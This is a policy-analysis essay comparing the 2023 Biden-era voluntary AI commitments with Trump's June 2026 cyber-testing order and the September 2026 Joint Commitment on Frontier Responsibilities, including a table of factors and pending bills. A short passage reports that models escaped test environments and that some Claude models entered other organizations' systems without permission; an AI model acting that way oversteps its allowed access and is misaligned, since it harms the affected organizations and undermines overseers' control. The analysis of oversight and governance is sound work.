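By the time Buchanan and Prabhakar gave these interviews, they knew that Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Hindsight can make a failure seem expected and a temporary measure seem like the original plan. In June 2024, Buchanan also misdated Biden's first call for legislation. He said Biden had been calling for it since the day he signed the October order, but Biden had done so three months earlier, when he announced the commitments. Buchanan gained nothing from the mistake, so it was probably honest.

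All three of his explanations also make the administration look reasonable. If it had no authority, Congress was responsible for the gap. If it preferred a light touch, the lack of rules was good judgment, and if nobody knew what to require, waiting was wise. His most trustworthy statements are the ones he had no reason to volunteer. He admitted that many people in government did not understand frontier AI well. He also said in June 2024 that a year earlier he would have predicted that the government would struggle to attract technical talent, but it had since hired hundreds of people and he was pleasantly surprised. His earlier pessimism is useful evidence that at least one senior official thought the government was short of expertise in June 2023, while the companies and the White House were negotiating the text.

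Official explanations may not include every reason for a decision. Discussing the 2022 chip restrictions at CSIS, Allen said that the law requires an agency to give reasons for a rule, but not every reason its officials had in mind. He asked Buchanan whether the approach of much more powerful AI had been one of the unstated reasons. Buchanan said that it had long been on his own mind but that he could not speak for his colleagues. The known facts about China's military use of the chips were enough to justify the decision, whatever other reasons officials had. The commitments needed even less agreement about reasons, because no law required the White House to give any. A lawyer worried about authority, an official focused on China and a chief of staff who wanted to move quickly could all have supported them without agreeing on why.

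## 2026: a second administration chooses voluntary commitments

In June 2026 President Donald Trump made a voluntary arrangement with AI companies that gave the government early access to powerful models, and in September he made another that covered the companies' own safety controls. Trump's party controlled both chambers of Congress, his officials had more practice at testing models than Biden's had in 2023, and AI systems had by then broken into other companies' computers. He also did not want the safety legislation Biden had called for. These differences help test the explanations for 2023, because a condition absent in 2026 can't be necessary for a government to settle for promises.

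### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House had seemed ready to sign a nearly identical draft in late May and had invited top AI executives, but Trump called it off. On 21 May he said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", apparently meaning America's lead in AI (quoted in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, binarybreakaway, 2026).

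In the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how capable a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects government networks, would use this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for handling those models before release.

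A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and then the two sides choose "trusted partners" who get the model next. The aim is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so a partner might be a company that runs a power grid. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, and the public release could be later still.

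A developer can also decline all of this without penalty. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order does not require safety tests. The classified tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was good at explaining how to grow a pathogen but harmless to computer networks would not qualify.

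Some lawyers and policy specialists doubted that the arrangement was as voluntary as it looked. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it "voluntary in form" but noted that it created NSA benchmarks and a government-run review period. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, went further, calling it a "de facto" licensing system. A company that hopes for government contracts or fears new rules may find it hard to decline.

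The administration kept the framework confidential, which made it difficult to judge how much pressure it put on companies. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish it. They worried that a framework shared only with the largest developers would entrench those companies, and that members of Congress were trying to write AI legislation without seeing it. In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered. The eight promises made in 2023 were available for anyone to read in full.

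The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasted the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". This exaggerates the difference. Biden's main binding requirement for frontier developers was to answer questions, and in 2024 his AI Safety Institute had already agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. The June framework extended that voluntary method to more agencies.

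### What six companies signed in September

By September the administration was under more pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, and in four of Anthropic's cases Claude models had entered other organizations' systems without permission. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought that slowing AI development would be good. The midterm elections were five weeks away.

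On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Some reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump ordered agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". All the companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the original seven signatories, did not sign the new one.

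Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems.
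2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

Large public companies organize their financial audits in much the same way, but outside accountants check the books against published accounting standards. The Joint Commitment included no equivalent standards for AI. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop some, but until those standards exist, an auditor can only judge a company's controls against the company's own goals.

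In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, an article for Brookings, former Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler (2026) objects mainly that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, was more favorable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono called the document "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but warned that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Wheeler has the better argument about the text, since a company could satisfy all four points with weak controls that work as designed. Whether that makes the document a failure depends partly on whether one expects the companies to write demanding standards later.

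The Joint Commitment improves on the 2023 promises by calling for companies to fix the problems they find in testing. In 2023 the companies promised to test their models but did not explicitly promise to act on alarming results. The 2026 document also isn't limited to future models stronger than any already released.

But none of the four points covers public reports, watermarks or the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues could score companies on the 2023 promises because some of the evidence was public. Anyone scoring companies on the Joint Commitment would have much less evidence, since the auditors report to each company's own board.

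The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch people misusing AI, but did not mention the FTC, the agency most likely to pursue a company for breaking a public promise.

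The two documents also treat future laws differently. In 2023 the White House called the commitments a first step toward "binding obligations". The 2026 signatories agreed only that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and committed to the measures whether or not that happened. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the agreement was "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said much the same. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as "mission accomplished".

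Trump said on the day of the signing that he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. Within a week he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Such a group can coordinate agencies, but a president can't give it power over companies unless Congress has granted that power.

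### The two choices side by side

| Factor | July 2023 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise in government | No ready test for frontier models, and roughly 20 people on NIST's AI programs | A renamed AI Safety Institute with testing agreements dating from 2024, and an order for a classified NSA benchmark |
| Statutory authority | No general power over frontier models | Still no general power |
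| Control of Congress | Republican House, Democratic Senate | Republicans in both chambers |
| Urgency | Officials feared harm from future models | Models had already hacked outside systems |
| Company preference | Two signatories publicly supported licensing | Some in the industry sought a shorter government review, while Amodei called for slower development |
| President's view | Wanted new laws but published no bill | Opposed new safety laws |
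| Form of the agreement | Voluntary, with no penalty | Voluntary, with no penalty |

Expertise, party control, urgency and the president's view all changed between the two agreements, but the government still had no general power over frontier models, and companies could still refuse to make commitments.

### Better tests and a united Congress

In June 2026 Trump ordered a sophisticated test and, in the same section of the order, denied that it could become the basis for a license. This suggests that a lack of tests was not the only obstacle to binding rules in 2023. Technical capacity is not enough to produce binding rules, though it may still be necessary for some of them. The government's capacity in 2026 was also uneven, since NIST had lost staff and the new benchmark covered only one kind of danger.

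The 2026 case weakens the idea that divided control of government explains voluntary commitments. Republicans held the White House, the House and the Senate, and still no law on frontier models passed. The privacy bill had already failed in 2022 while Democrats held all three. Even when one party controls both chambers, most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate. Duball described Congress as "at an impasse" in September 2026, so gridlock in a broader sense could still explain the commitments.

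But Congress's failure in 2026 is weak evidence of what would have happened if the president had wanted a law. Trump supported some federal AI legislation. He had published a legislative framework in March, and on the day of the Joint Commitment he asked Congress to write the term "super intelligence" into law. However, he resisted new safety requirements for developers, and Vance praised the administration's preference that day for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

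House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a different reason for the lack of a law. He told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in a report the House's AI task force had published less than two years earlier, and that consensus was "elusive". His remark supports Zients's 2023 argument that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. It was also politically convenient, because Johnson was speaking beside a president who did not want a bill.

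### A greater emergency, and no firmer response

The danger was more concrete in 2026 than in 2023, but speed had little to do with Trump's choice of voluntary commitments. He had already taken the time to prepare an executive order in June, and he made that voluntary too. Adding a short reporting requirement like Biden's would have taken little extra work. Trump also delayed the order because he worried about slowing the industry down.

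Speed can explain why a government starts with promises but not why it adds no binding rules afterward, so it remains a better explanation for 2023 than for 2026. In 2023, the White House followed the promises with a binding reporting requirement 101 days later. As of 5 December 2026, 67 days after the Joint Commitment, Trump does not appear to have imposed anything similar.

### A dropped demand

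The June order can be compared with an earlier draft, a kind of evidence about company influence that is missing for 2023. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the May version would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and Trump signed an order with 30. The companies seem to have moved the government most of the way toward what they wanted.

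Industry pressure does not explain why the framework was voluntary, however. BGR found only one other notable difference between the versions, a role for the commerce secretary, so the May draft was presumably voluntary too. Companies apparently bargained over the details of a framework they were already free to ignore. Something similar may have happened in the 2023 negotiation.

Political donations are another reason to suspect company influence. Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the Joint Commitment, and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. These donations can't have created Trump's dislike of AI regulation, because he had already promised before the 2024 election to repeal Biden's AI order. But they may have given OpenAI better access to him.

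The companies also disagreed among themselves. Amodei was the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, and several other developers at the meeting had called for some control over its pace, yet the four points do not limit how fast companies may advance. In 2023 Altman and Microsoft had supported licensing and then signed a text without it. In both years some signatories publicly asked for more than they promised, which is some evidence against the view that the companies simply got the weakest rules they could.

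### Different reasons for the same choice

Both administrations lacked statutory authority, but this probably mattered much less in 2026 than in 2023. Trump rejected licensing in writing and gave no sign of wanting more power over developers, so he would probably have chosen a voluntary agreement even if Congress had given him that power. Biden, by contrast, used the Defense Production Act to demand reports in October 2023, which suggests that more authority could have changed what he did.

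In July 2023, Biden administration officials said they were working closely with Congress on legislation to regulate AI (Michigan Public, 2023). Trump continued to oppose federal legislation even after AI systems had hacked other companies. Biden accepted voluntary commitments partly because he could not quickly get anything stronger, while Trump seems to have preferred them. A president's support for a law therefore does not reliably predict whether one will pass, but it does considerably affect how hard he looks for binding powers in the meantime.

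Comparing two cases can show that a factor isn't necessary for an outcome, but not that it had no effect. A divided Congress could have been a cause of Biden's choice even though Trump made a similar choice without one, because different causes can lead to similar choices.

Both cases also ended in voluntary agreements, so neither shows what would have led an American president to choose binding rules for frontier models. The 2022 chip restrictions and the European Union's AI law are more useful for that. The second case was not independent of the first. Five of the six companies had already made promises to a White House, those promises had placed little burden on them, and officials in 2026 could see that such an agreement was easy to get.

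The two administrations also had different goals. Biden's officials were trying to manage a broad set of risks, including discrimination and deception. In June 2026, Trump's officials were mainly trying to get powerful cyber tools to American defenders before attackers had them. Companies that want to sell such tools have their own reasons to cooperate.

### Binding rules in December 2026

In early December 2026, no federal statute required developers to test frontier models or get approval before releasing them, but members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals. In July 2023, the White House had no comparable bill to endorse. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

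Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is close to the licensing Altman recommended to the Senate in May 2023.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has one Republican supporter. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The liability rule would directly address the hacking incidents. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which neither the 2023 commitments nor the Joint Commitment includes.

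All three proposals will expire on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it passes them first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers after winning the November midterms. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. A bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

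Even if the SAFE AI Act became law as early as January 2027, most of its measures would not begin until July 2028, because they take effect 18 months after enactment. That would be five years after the first seven companies made their voluntary commitments.
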